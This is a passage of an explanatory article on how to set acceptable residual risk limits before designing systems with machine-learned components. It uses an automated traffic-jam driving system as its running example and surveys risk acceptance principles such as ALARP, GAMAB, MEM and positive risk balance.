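# Setting an acceptable residual risk boundary before designing AI-enabled systems

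## Risk, hazards and machine-learned components

A residual risk boundary is a limit that developers set, before designing a system, on the risk that may remain once it is in use. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long worked towards such limits. Machine learning makes these limits more important because a component that learned its behaviour from data will sometimes give a wrong answer even when nothing in it is broken. Repairs do not eliminate these errors, so the people responsible for the system have to decide how much of the resulting risk they will accept.

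One example is BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which steers, brakes and accelerates the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind it. "L3" means Level 3 on the engineering society SAE's scale of driving automation, at which the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the driver may answer e-mail but must take the wheel back on request. BMW introduced the system in 2024 and planned to drop it from the 7 Series in April 2026 because the sensors are expensive and the system works in so few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The method is still relevant, though Werling and colleagues warn that their examples give up some realism for clarity, above all in the numbers.

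### One scene and its vocabulary

Suppose the car is moving in slow traffic while its driver is busy with e-mail, and someone gets out of a stranded vehicle and steps into the lane.

*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. This definition is close to the one in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which adapted its basic terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards. In the traffic jam, the harm might be a broken leg or a death. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a moving car with a person in its path. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon University course on machine learning in production, treats a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident; in the traffic jam, the person may jump out of the way.

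*Hazardous behaviour* is something the whole car does, or fails to do, that can lead to harm. Failing to brake for the person is one example. Braking hard for a person who does not exist is another, because the driver behind may run into the car. The definition deliberately omits the cause. Werling and colleagues give four very different causes of false braking, all of which can lead to the same injury: a programming error, a flipped bit in the hardware, a learned component that misclassifies an object, and a small leftover error in a filter that estimates motion. They add that for most hazardous behaviours of a Level 3 car, engineers cannot rule out any type of cause in advance, so the first analysis looks only at what the vehicle does on the road.

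*Risk* combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, includes the same two elements. Safety analysts often combine them into a single figure, the expected harm. Depending on how injuries are weighted, a thousand bruises can then equal one death, though few people would treat them as interchangeable. Werling and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a separate rate for each level of injury, in events per hour of driving.

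Engineers then take measures to reduce the risk, for example by adding a second type of sensor, making the brakes respond faster or capping the speed. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after those measures. No sensor can remove all of it. At 60 km/h a car covers five metres in about a third of a second, so it will hit somebody who steps out five metres ahead even if it detects them at once.

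The last basic term is the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft UN regulation for automated driving, lists the definition of this domain among the points the draft emphasizes. For the example car, Werling and colleagues choose traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels. They exclude rain, construction sites, the stretch before an exit and the moment when the jam dissolves. If any of these occurs, the car prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane.

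These exclusions are also safety measures. A speed cap makes collisions less severe, and staying out of the rain avoids some of the worst conditions for the sensors and brakes. Werling and colleagues judge that changing the product so that a dangerous situation becomes rarer or less severe usually reduces risk more than any other measure. The domain is also needed to interpret every later number, since a rate of injuries per hour is meaningless until someone specifies which hours count.

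### Safety as a property of the whole system

The pedestrian detector in such a car cannot be called safe or unsafe on its own, because it only turns sensor data into a list of objects. Harm can occur only when a controller uses that list to move a heavy vehicle on a road shared with people. The *Safety* chapter therefore maintains that neither software nor a learned model can be unsafe by itself, and that nobody can establish the safety of a system by analysing the model alone.

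Werling and colleagues give the example of a steering assistant that fails to keep its lane, drifting gently, about once in 1,000 hours. They think a sensible acceptance criterion might allow this rate in a car whose driver is watching the road with hands on the wheel, because the driver will most likely correct the drift. If the driver is reading e-mail instead, the assistant's code and failure rate are the same, but nobody is ready to stop the car from drifting towards the next lane.

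The same reasoning separates safety from reliability, which concerns how often a component fails to meet its specification. The *Safety* chapter borrows an illustration from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurized flammable gas less likely to burst, but when it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a relief valve that lets gas escape early. In the traffic jam example, a better detector misses pedestrians less often, but each miss is as dangerous as before. A lower speed, or a second sensor that can trigger the brakes without the first, makes a miss less likely to cause serious harm.

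A perfectly reliable system can still be dangerous. Werling and colleagues mention potholes as an example. If nobody wrote a requirement for the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed still meets its specification.

Engineers can therefore build a safe car from machine-learned components that make mistakes. However, the detector's accuracy, no matter how high, does not by itself establish whether the car is safe enough.

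### How a learned component differs from written software

A conventional software component starts from a written functional specification, so a reviewer can compare the code with the specification and find the line that violates it. The National Academies observe that a set of training examples replaces this specification for a component that learns from data. To build a pedestrian detector, a team collects images, people draw a labeled box around each pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to minimize errors on those images. The car as a whole still has written requirements, but only the labeled boxes define what counts as a pedestrian, including when someone is crouching beside a wheel or half hidden behind an open door.

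A specification of this kind is always incomplete, because no team can collect every possible combination of camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples, which does not hold well for some learning algorithms. The bounding boxes in the examples may also be missing or badly placed.

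The second difference is that a learned component makes errors at some rate even when its developers have built it correctly. Training rarely eliminates every error on the training images, and a model that made no errors on them could still fail on new ones. The National Academies compare ImageNet, a standard image recognition test on which a 5% error rate is considered excellent, with conventional safety engineering, where critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because mislabeling one photograph is different from a subsystem failing, and a car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive frames. Still, the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, and the committee considers it "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

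Third, the error rate varies with the conditions. Darkness, fog and distance all make images ambiguous. Learning also adds bias, because an algorithm that minimises average error gains most from common cases and will sacrifice accuracy on rare ones, such as a person on foot on a motorway. Models also learn accidental patterns. For example, one system told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The error rate also changes if the mix of situations changes after release. The National Academies cite medical imaging systems that were trained on a university hospital's patients and then used on a very different population elsewhere.

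For these reasons, a single average error rate is a poor measure of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) made this argument early, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. Standard training minimises average error over a set of examples, assuming that they come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. Where that assumption fails, or where the training set has very few examples of some kind of case, nobody knows the probability of a harmful error. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both calculable risk and uncertainty about harms whose probability is unknown.

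Three further properties make the uncertainty hard to remove. Engineers cannot find the gaps in a large neural network by inspecting its parameters. The network does not reliably detect whether a new input resembles anything in its training data. Small deliberate changes to an image, or stickers on a real road sign, can cause large mistakes.

The operational design domain reduces the range of conditions that the training data must cover, but the car must still detect when it is leaving that domain. If the domain excludes rain and the rain detector is itself a learned component, the detector will sometimes miss rain and the car will keep driving outside the domain.

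### Faults and performance insufficiencies

Engineers have traditionally dealt with errors by removing them. If a car fails to brake because a program tries to read from an empty memory address, the error is a *fault*. Engineers trace it and correct the code, and the error does not return. ISO 26262 is the main automotive standard for such cases. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Vocabulary*, it covers malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems but not their nominal performance.

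A *performance insufficiency* is a wrong or late output from a component that is working as built. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that, to avoid hitting pedestrians, the car shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the distance along the road. The requirement is not excessive, since a car at 60 km/h covers 50 m in three seconds, but no current perception system meets it every time. Engineers who test hard enough will always find a case that violates it, and after any improvement they still cannot be certain that the system will handle a new combination of light, clothing and background.

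The team can collect more images of the kind that caused a miss and retrain the detector. It may then recognise the person it missed before, and the overall miss rate should fall, but the team can't fix misses once and for all as it can a software bug. If it had to resolve every identified error, it would never release the car. It still needs the requirement to have something to test against, so the solution is to keep the requirement and specify how often the car may violate it.

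Under ISO 26262, engineers already estimate the risk that remains from random failures in chips and wires, which no design correction can entirely prevent. Werling and colleagues extend this idea to perception, which is more complicated because the size of a perception error often varies continuously and depends on the weather and on how other vehicles move.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from performance insufficiencies and from gaps in the specification, such as the missing pothole requirement. It treats both separately from faults because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues accept that the measures differ but object to running two parallel frameworks, since much of the development work is the same and some responsibilities can end up covered by neither. The boundary between the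 categories is also less clear than the definitions suggest. If a training set contains no wheelchair users, developers can find and correct that omission much as they would a fault, although on the road it appears as a series of missed detections. Developers can make the failures that remain after such corrections rarer, but they cannot eliminate them.

### Why somebody has to name a level

Some risk will therefore remain in the traffic jam, from missed pedestrians, random hardware failures, and people who step out too close to the car. The system can still count as safe, because engineers often define "safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk. Regulators have taken up the same idea. The first UN rules for fully automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules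 adopted for self-driving cars*.

The hardest part is deciding what risk is "unreasonable". Engineers can use tests and simulations to estimate how often the car will injure somebody, but the results cannot establish whether that is too often. The National Academies call the socially acceptable level of risk *tolerable risk* and note that it depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may have different levels in commercial and military use. Setting the level too high exposes people to injuries they should not have to bear, while setting it too low can keep a useful system off the road. Choosing between those errors requires a value judgement, which the committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to make together. Until somebody has made that judgement and written down the harm and its permitted rate, the engineers working on the pedestrian detector cannot know what miss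 rate is acceptable.

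## What a residual risk boundary states

Two people who agree on a harm and its permitted rate can still disagree about whether a car has stayed within the limit if they count different victims or hours. A usable boundary therefore specifies the harm and its severity, the people exposed, the unit of use, the limit, the operational design domain, the causes that count, and the period it covers.

### A declaration for the traffic-jam system

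Werling and colleagues grade harm with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a six-point scale that accident researchers use worldwide, and simplify it to three levels: light or worse (from grade 1), severe or worse (from grade 3) and fatal (from grade 5). Each level includes the more serious ones, so a death also counts against the limits for severe and light injuries. In their invented example, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The system has to do better than human drivers at every level, which is one of several principles for choosing a limit, and a safety factor greater than 1 adds a margin. An illustrative factor of 3 gives these limits:

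| Injury level | Human drivers, per billion hours | Limit for the system, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 900 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A complete declaration could then read:

> In every year that cars with this system are on the road, the expected number of people injured per hour of active driving, averaged over the fleet, shall stay below the three limits in the table. The count includes the car's occupants, the occupants of other vehicles and pedestrians. The system may drive only in traffic jams on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. It may drive by day, at night and in tunnels, but not in rain, at construction sites or just before an exit. Active driving lasts until the driver has taken over, even if the car has left these conditions or has stopped in its lane. The causes covered include faults, performance insufficiencies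 and gaps in the specification, but not deliberate attacks or collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent.

The second limit allows one severe or fatal injury in 20 million hours. If 100,000 cars each spent 100 hours a year driving themselves in traffic jams, that would be one such injury every two years and one death every thirty years.

Even in the declaration above, it must be clear what is being counted. Werling and colleagues define their rate in events per hour, but their example counts injuries and deaths. If one collision injures four people, the first method counts one and the second counts four. The declaration above counts people.

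### One collision, several disputes

Suppose it starts to rain, but the car does not detect the rain and keeps driving. Two minutes later, the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there. A van hits it from behind, and the van's passenger breaks a leg.

Without an injury scale, nobody can say whether the broken leg counts as severe or light, and without a list of the people exposed, the manufacturer could reply that no user was harmed. The distinction between users and others matters because people accept more risk from something that benefits them. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) proposes a limit of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per year for a person who uses an automated car on German motorways. For a passer-by, its limit on the new risk from all such cars together is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 34 times lower. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements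 for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* also divides other road users by how they take part in traffic. The declaration above sets only one average for everybody, so a design that protected its buyers at the expense of people in other vehicles could still comply. A stricter version would set a limit for each group.

The manufacturer might also blame the van driver for following too closely, but under the declaration the injury still counts because the car could have prevented the collision by not braking. The list of causes also matters inside the company. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes electronic failures and functional insufficiencies from security attacks and mechanical failures, and different standards or regulations cover each. If the boundary does not specify which of these causes count, each team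 can assume that a given injury belongs in someone else's analysis.

The declaration counts all the time during which the system is in control, even when rain puts the car outside its operational design domain. Otherwise, a car with a poor rain detector would have a better record than one with a good detector, because its worst hours would be left out of the statistics.

Finally, the period determines whether early users may bear more risk than later ones. According to Junietz and colleagues, each new generation of airliners started with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. An average over a fleet's whole life would permit such a start, while a yearly limit would not. Junietz and colleagues would tolerate some extra risk at first because a new system improves through experience on the road. Anyone who agrees with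 them has to include that allowance in the boundary.

### Boundaries in words

A boundary can also be qualitative. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of Level 3 systems, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues point out that the regulation does not define "risk".

Such wording helps investigators after a collision, because they can ask what a careful driver would have done, even in a situation that nobody foresaw. It may also be more demanding than the table, because accident statistics include drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. However, engineers cannot divide a standard like "competently and carefully" among hazards or use it to calculate a permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector. They need a numerical boundary for that, and someone has to justify how the number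 follows from the wording.

### Estimates, targets, grades and scores

Several other quantities can be confused with a residual risk boundary. One is an estimate of the actual risk, which describes a particular design and changes with each software version. If engineers estimate that the traffic-jam system will cause 7 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour, which exceeds the boundary of 5 × 10⁻⁸, they have to change the design or its operating conditions, not the boundary.

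A *validation target* is the test result that counts as evidence that the boundary is met. Under the EU's rules for automated driving, quoted in *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), the manufacturer defines acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. The criterion is that the system may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and the target is an amount of test driving on real roads. A company that adopted the same criterion but tested in a different way would have a different target.

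A *safety integrity level* grades how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. Salem and colleagues cite IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which defines integrity as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its specified safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time. The highest grade in that standard corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The fatal limit in the table, 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, falls in the same range, but it is a limit on deaths, not on failures of a function. The automotive grades are even further from a residual risk boundary, because ISO 26262 assigns them using classes of severity, exposure and controllability. Salem and colleagues observe that the standard does not state the acceptable risk behind the grades or how much each one reduces risk.

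Of all these measures, a machine-learned detector's accuracy least resembles a residual risk boundary. An accuracy score usually gives equal weight to a pedestrian in the car's path and one behind the crash barrier. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that results from individual scenes or small test sets must be extrapolated before they can inform a judgment of overall safety. It also describes work by Berk and colleagues, who distinguish the rate of safety-critical perception failures from the rate of all perception failures by weighting each failure between 0 and 1 according to where in the field of view it occurs.

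### Averages and single situations

The declaration limits the average risk that a technology poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. Betschinske and colleagues call this *macroscopic risk*. *Microscopic risk* is the risk in a single scene or scenario, such as when a person steps out in front of a car moving at a particular speed. A system with low macroscopic risk can still be dangerous in rare situations.

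Figures in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) show how large the difference can be. The paper allows an automated car to hit a pedestrian at more than 40 km/h at most once in a billion hours. It assumes that a car travelling at 70 km/h meets a pedestrian in the road once in 10,000 hours on a city street, but only once in 10 million hours on a highway. The limit therefore allows 1 in 100,000 encounters to end in such an impact on the city street, and 1 in 100 on the highway. A driver who gets out of a stranded car on the highway may face a thousand times the risk per encounter under the same hourly limit.

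Some people will find this acceptable, since effort spent on common dangers saves more lives. Anyone who objects would need to add a requirement for that situation, because a stricter limit on the average may not help that driver. UN Regulation No. 157 includes such requirements, for example deceleration values for certain scenarios.

Average risk is hard to derive from single situations. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Junietz, 2019) notes that measures of how close a scene came to an accident exist, the best known being time to collision, but that their connection to accident probability is unknown. A count of critical scenes is therefore not enough to estimate how many people the system will injure.

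### The quantitative risk norm

The table has three limits because a single limit would let a reduction in one kind of harm offset an increase in another. To compare severities on a common scale, Junietz and colleagues assume that each step up is ten times worse, though they acknowledge that there is no standard weighting. If a slight injury counts as one point, a severe injury as 10 and a death as 100, the human drivers in the example score 3,150 points per billion hours. A car that killed 31 people in the same number of hours but caused no slight or severe injuries would score 3,100, so it would pass a single limit set at the human drivers' score despite causing three times as many deaths.

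Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, rule this out by dividing harm into consequence classes and giving each class its own strict limit on frequency. Civil aviation similarly sets numerical targets for failure conditions classed as major or worse, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Warg and colleagues also include classes for events that injure nobody, such as a near miss that frightens a pedestrian or a light bump that damages bodywork. People will tolerate higher frequencies for these events.

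The next step is to sort every conceivable incident into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. In one of their made-up examples, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. Of these collisions, 70% cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones, so ten collisions use up seven units of the first class's allowance and three of the second's. The contributions of all *n* incident types must then stay within the limit *F* of each class *j*:

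f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Fⱼ, for every class j

If the sum is too high in any class, engineers must make at least one of the contributing incidents rarer, even if another class has allowance to spare. Werling and colleagues' levels are slightly more flexible. Because "severe or worse" also includes deaths, a car that kills fewer people is allowed to cause more severe injuries, but it can't make up for extra deaths by causing fewer severe injuries.

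Separate limits can rule out a car that is safer than human drivers. A car that killed nobody but caused 400 light injuries per billion hours would exceed the limit of 300. Human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths over the same number of hours, so a weighted score would rightly accept the car. The people who set the norm can reduce this problem by choosing a generous limit for light injuries, but they have to do so in advance.

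The norm also does not specify who suffers the harm within a class. Warg and colleagues warn that if all the victims were children, because children are harder to avoid than adults, even a low number of deaths would hardly be acceptable. They expect controversy over writing down how many people a product may kill per hour, but reply that existing standards already contain such allowances implicitly, which makes inconsistencies harder to find.

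### Slow vehicles

The unit of a risk limit can determine whether a system meets it. Junietz and colleagues' limit for users is equivalent to 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre, or 2.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at their assumed speed of 100 km/h. A shuttle that has one fatal accident in 10 million hours has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than half the hourly limit. But if it travels at only 10 km/h, its rate is 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, almost five times the limit per kilometre.

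Risk per kilometre is the fairer measure for a shuttle that replaces car journeys, because passengers want to reach a destination and a slower trip exposes them for longer. It works badly for the traffic-jam system, since a stationary car can be hit from behind while covering no distance. Risk per hour is better there, provided the human figures also come from hours spent in jams. Aviation usually counts accidents per flight because most happen during take-off and landing.

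### Diagnostic aids

An imaginary program examines scans from 10,000 patients, 50 of whom have a tumour. At one setting it misses 5 tumours and raises 300 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting it misses 2 and raises 900. The first setting makes fewer errors in total but misses more tumours, so the better choice depends on whether the boundary limits total errors or missed tumours. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A missed tumour delays a sick patient's treatment, while a false alarm may send a healthy patient for an unnecessary biopsy.

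Automatic emergency braking involves a similar conflict. Warg and colleagues describe a car with a pedestrian in front and a heavy truck behind, with no obvious way to specify a function that avoids both collisions. A boundary for the diagnostic program needs one limit for patients with a tumour and another for patients without one. Classes based on severity alone would not be enough, because a serious biopsy complication could fall into the same class as a late diagnosis.

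The unit matters here too. Five missed tumours are 0.05% of the patients scanned but 10% of those who are ill. In a clinic where tumours are ten times as common, the same program would miss about ten times as many per patient scanned. It would then exceed a limit set per patient scanned, even though each sick patient's chance of a missed tumour had not changed.

### Assistants with a human in charge

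If a steering assistant drifts once in 1,000 hours, the driver has to correct it. Salem and colleagues explain that, as long as the driver can overrule such a system, the driver's ability has served as the reference for acceptable risk. A boundary for harm must apply to the assistant and driver together. If the driver fails to correct one drift in 10,000, the car leaves its lane uncorrected once in 10 million hours. If the driver comes to trust the assistant and misses one drift in 1,000, uncorrected lane departures become ten times as frequent, even though the software hasn't changed.

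*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) finds that the usual formulas for risk have no term for this interaction. Its case study is a system that warns operators refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen if the gas is likely to reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Untrained, inattentive operators can become complacent when the warning system is very reliable. The paper proposes multiplying the risk by a factor between 0 and 2 that reflects the operators' competence, the transparency of the AI and the organization's safety culture. The case study is only qualitative, and a factor capped at 2 could not represent the tenfold change in the steering example. It would be more informative to declare the boundary for the human and the machine together, record the share of errors the human is expected to catch, and measure that share in use.

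## Principles for choosing the level of acceptable risk

The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour comes from choosing to measure the car against human drivers and to require it to do three times better. Someone else could reasonably choose differently. Engineers use several *risk acceptance principles*, which are rules for choosing the level of a boundary. The limits these principles produce for the same car can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lists four principles and permits others. Junietz and colleagues find three of the four in EN 50126, a European railway standard whose development began in the 1990s.

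### As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)

Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, engineers keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Koopman and Widen (2024) name it as the main criterion of British regulators in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. The principle sets an upper bound, above which nobody may take the risk, and a lower bound, below which the risk needs no further reduction. Between the two, people may take a risk for the sake of a benefit, but they must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

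EN 50126 gives no values for the two bounds. Junietz and colleagues take theirs from Risk & Reliability Associates, which puts the upper bound at about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk of dying on the roads. The lower bound is about 10⁻⁷, roughly the chance that lightning strikes a given person. If a driver used the traffic-jam system for 100 hours a year at the fatal limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car would cause 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths a year. Even if the driver were always the victim, this would be about 1/300 of the upper bound and a little over three times the lower one, so the decision depends on cost.

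A fleet of 100,000 such cars, each driving itself for 1,000 hours over its life, would cause five severe or fatal injuries if its risk were exactly at the boundary. An extra sensor that halved the risk would prevent 2.5 of them. At €200 per car, it would cost €20 million, or €8 million per injury prevented. A software change that also halved the risk, but cost €500,000 in total, would cost €200,000 per injury prevented. If the company and its regulator valued preventing such an injury at €1 million, and accepted costs of up to three times that value as proportionate, the engineers would have to make the software change but could leave out the sensor.

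Nobody can do this calculation before a design exists, because the cost of the next improvement depends on the design. ALARP therefore gives engineers no starting number other than its two bounds. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, treats ALARP as the rule for when to stop repeating the cycle of finding dangerous scenarios and improving the car. This rule still requires a usable estimate of the current risk. For performance insufficiencies, the review leaves that estimate to future research, because data on human driving may not describe how automated cars behave.

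The two bounds can still be declared in advance, and the cost argument can be made once there is a design. Some failures that would be acceptable in a comparison with human drivers are also unacceptable under ALARP. Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, argues in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that a comparison with accident statistics may not be sufficient if existing standards and good engineering practice could make a car much safer than the average human driver. His reason is that engineers have a duty to remove risks that a more rigorous development process would have avoided.

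### At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB)

The GAMAB principle requires that the residual risk of a new system not exceed that of an equivalent system whose risk people already accept. GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Some texts call it GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent*.

"Overall" means that a new system may be worse in some respects as long as the total risk is no higher. In the running example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Suppose 10 of these come from needless braking. An automated car that caused 40 such injuries by needless braking and 90 in all other ways would pass with a total of 130, even though its needless braking would cause four times as many injuries as that of human drivers.

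The reference level also changes as systems improve. The first traffic-jam system has to match human drivers, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it achieves 5 × 10⁻⁸, a regulator could reasonably hold its successor to that figure. A strict reading of the principle would have grounded several generations of airliners because of their accident rates in the first years.

Critics also question whether automated driving has a predecessor. Burton notes that one could treat the average human driver as the existing system, but could equally call automated driving a fundamentally new technology that replaces nothing. A driver who answers e-mail in a traffic jam is arguably doing something that no earlier car allowed, and might otherwise have taken the train.

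Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, nevertheless propose a version of this principle in which a system with learned components should be "globally at least equivalent" to one without AI or to human performance. They think the technology is changing too fast for the question to have a definitive answer, and they offer their method as the most practical one for now. This seems right for the traffic jam. The van driver behind the car wants to know how often it will brake for no reason, and that frequency can be compared with a human driver's even if the technology is new.

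### Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)

The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle can be applied without an existing system for comparison. It takes the lowest death rate of any age group, which occurs at about ten years old, and requires that a new technical system not add significantly to it. Because people are exposed to several technical systems at once, EN 50126 allows each system one twentieth of that rate. Using recent mortality figures, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year, which implies a minimum death rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one death a year among 20,000 ten-year-olds.

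For a commuter who uses the traffic-jam system for 100 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, more than seven times the fatal limit in the running example. For a chauffeur who uses it for 1,000 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is stricter than the one in the running example. The same car could therefore satisfy MEM for the commuter and violate it for the chauffeur.

The death rate of ten-year-olds has little to do with cars. If medicine saves more children, the limit for cars becomes stricter even though nothing about driving has changed. The one-twentieth share is also a convention. MEM covers only deaths, and it limits the risk to each person but not the total number of deaths. If 50 million people each ran a risk at the limit, 125 of them would die every year, and MEM would permit this even if human drivers killed fewer.

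One argument for MEM is that its limit is close to the level of involuntary risk that people accept elsewhere. Junietz and colleagues summarise research by Fritzsche, who found that people will accept almost any risk in a voluntary activity they enjoy, such as free climbing. The accepted level is around 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year for work, about 10⁻⁶ for involuntary risks such as dying in a train crash as a passenger, and about 10⁻⁷ for major technologies such as nuclear power. Junietz and colleagues warn, however, that customers may still reject a scientifically acceptable limit, especially if a fatal accident happens by chance in the first days of use.

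### Positive risk balance

The *positive risk balance* principle comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which advised the German transport ministry. Its 2017 report held that licensing automated systems was not justifiable unless it promised at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Koopman and Widen report that a further rule accepts risks that technology cannot avoid if the balance is positive, and that the German car industry has since used the principle as its guide to acceptable safety. A positive risk balance requires a system to reduce risk compared with not using it, whereas GAMAB requires only that a new system be as safe as an older one.

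Werling and colleagues write the condition for each level of injury as

k × λ(system) < λ(human), with k greater than 1

Here λ is the average number of events per hour and k is the safety factor. With 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving, the human rate for severe injury or worse is (140 + 10) / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. (Werling and colleagues call this class "slight injuries", but on their scale it begins at severe.) With an assumed safety factor of 3, the system's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the boundary used in the running example.

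A safety factor is needed partly because the human rate is uncertain. If ten deaths were a real count, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would be about 5 to 18. For 150 injuries, it would be about 127 to 176, which is much narrower relative to the count. Dividing by three gives a fatal limit of 3.3 deaths per billion hours, below the bottom of the range for deaths. The hours driven are also an estimate. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 deals with similar uncertainty in its example of automatic emergency braking. It combines the highest plausible mileage with the lowest plausible number of rear-end collisions to get the lowest plausible collision rate for human drivers. A safety factor can then make the criterion stricter.

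The other question is how much improvement people want. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues, who found in 2018 that people might tolerate an automated car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. They contrast this with a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, known for the idea that a 10% improvement is reason enough to deploy. For severe injury or worse, a 10% improvement gives a limit of 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fivefold improvement 3 × 10⁻⁸, and a hundredfold improvement 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. All three satisfy the principle. The factor of 3 in the running example is below the four to five times that Liu and colleagues found people might tolerate.

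#### The human baseline

The comparison can also mislead if the human baseline is poorly chosen. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. If engineers designed a car for the safest roads but took the human fatality rate from the most dangerous ones, the car could meet a safety factor of 3 and still be about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers on the roads where it operates. Vehicle age, weather and the driver's condition can distort the baseline in the same way. Someone also has to decide whether to include drunk drivers in the baseline.

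The human baseline therefore has to cover the same operational design domain as the car. Suppose that rain accounts for 20% of the hours in traffic jams but 40% of the severe or fatal injuries. If engineers exclude rain from the domain, 90 injuries in 800 million hours remain, and the human rate falls from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. With the same safety factor, the limit for the car drops to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. Werling and colleagues mention this effect as a drawback of restricting the domain. Nolte and colleagues observe that the EU's rules tie the acceptance criteria to the operational design domain, while UN Regulation No. 157 does not.

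Koopman and Widen describe another distortion, which they call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose that the average car on the road causes 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and that a new model with automatic emergency braking causes 90 when a person drives it and 120 when the computer drives. The computer looks 20% safer than the average car, but only because the braking system's benefit hides the fact that the computer causes a third more injuries than a person driving the same model. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

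The principle compares using the system with not using it, so the fair baseline is the same model of car with the system switched off, in the same kind of traffic. Koopman and Widen think such a detailed baseline is technically achievable. They add that a tenfold or larger margin would make the smaller differences unimportant, but would also demand more safety than a positive balance requires.

### Effectively no fleet incidents (ENFLI)

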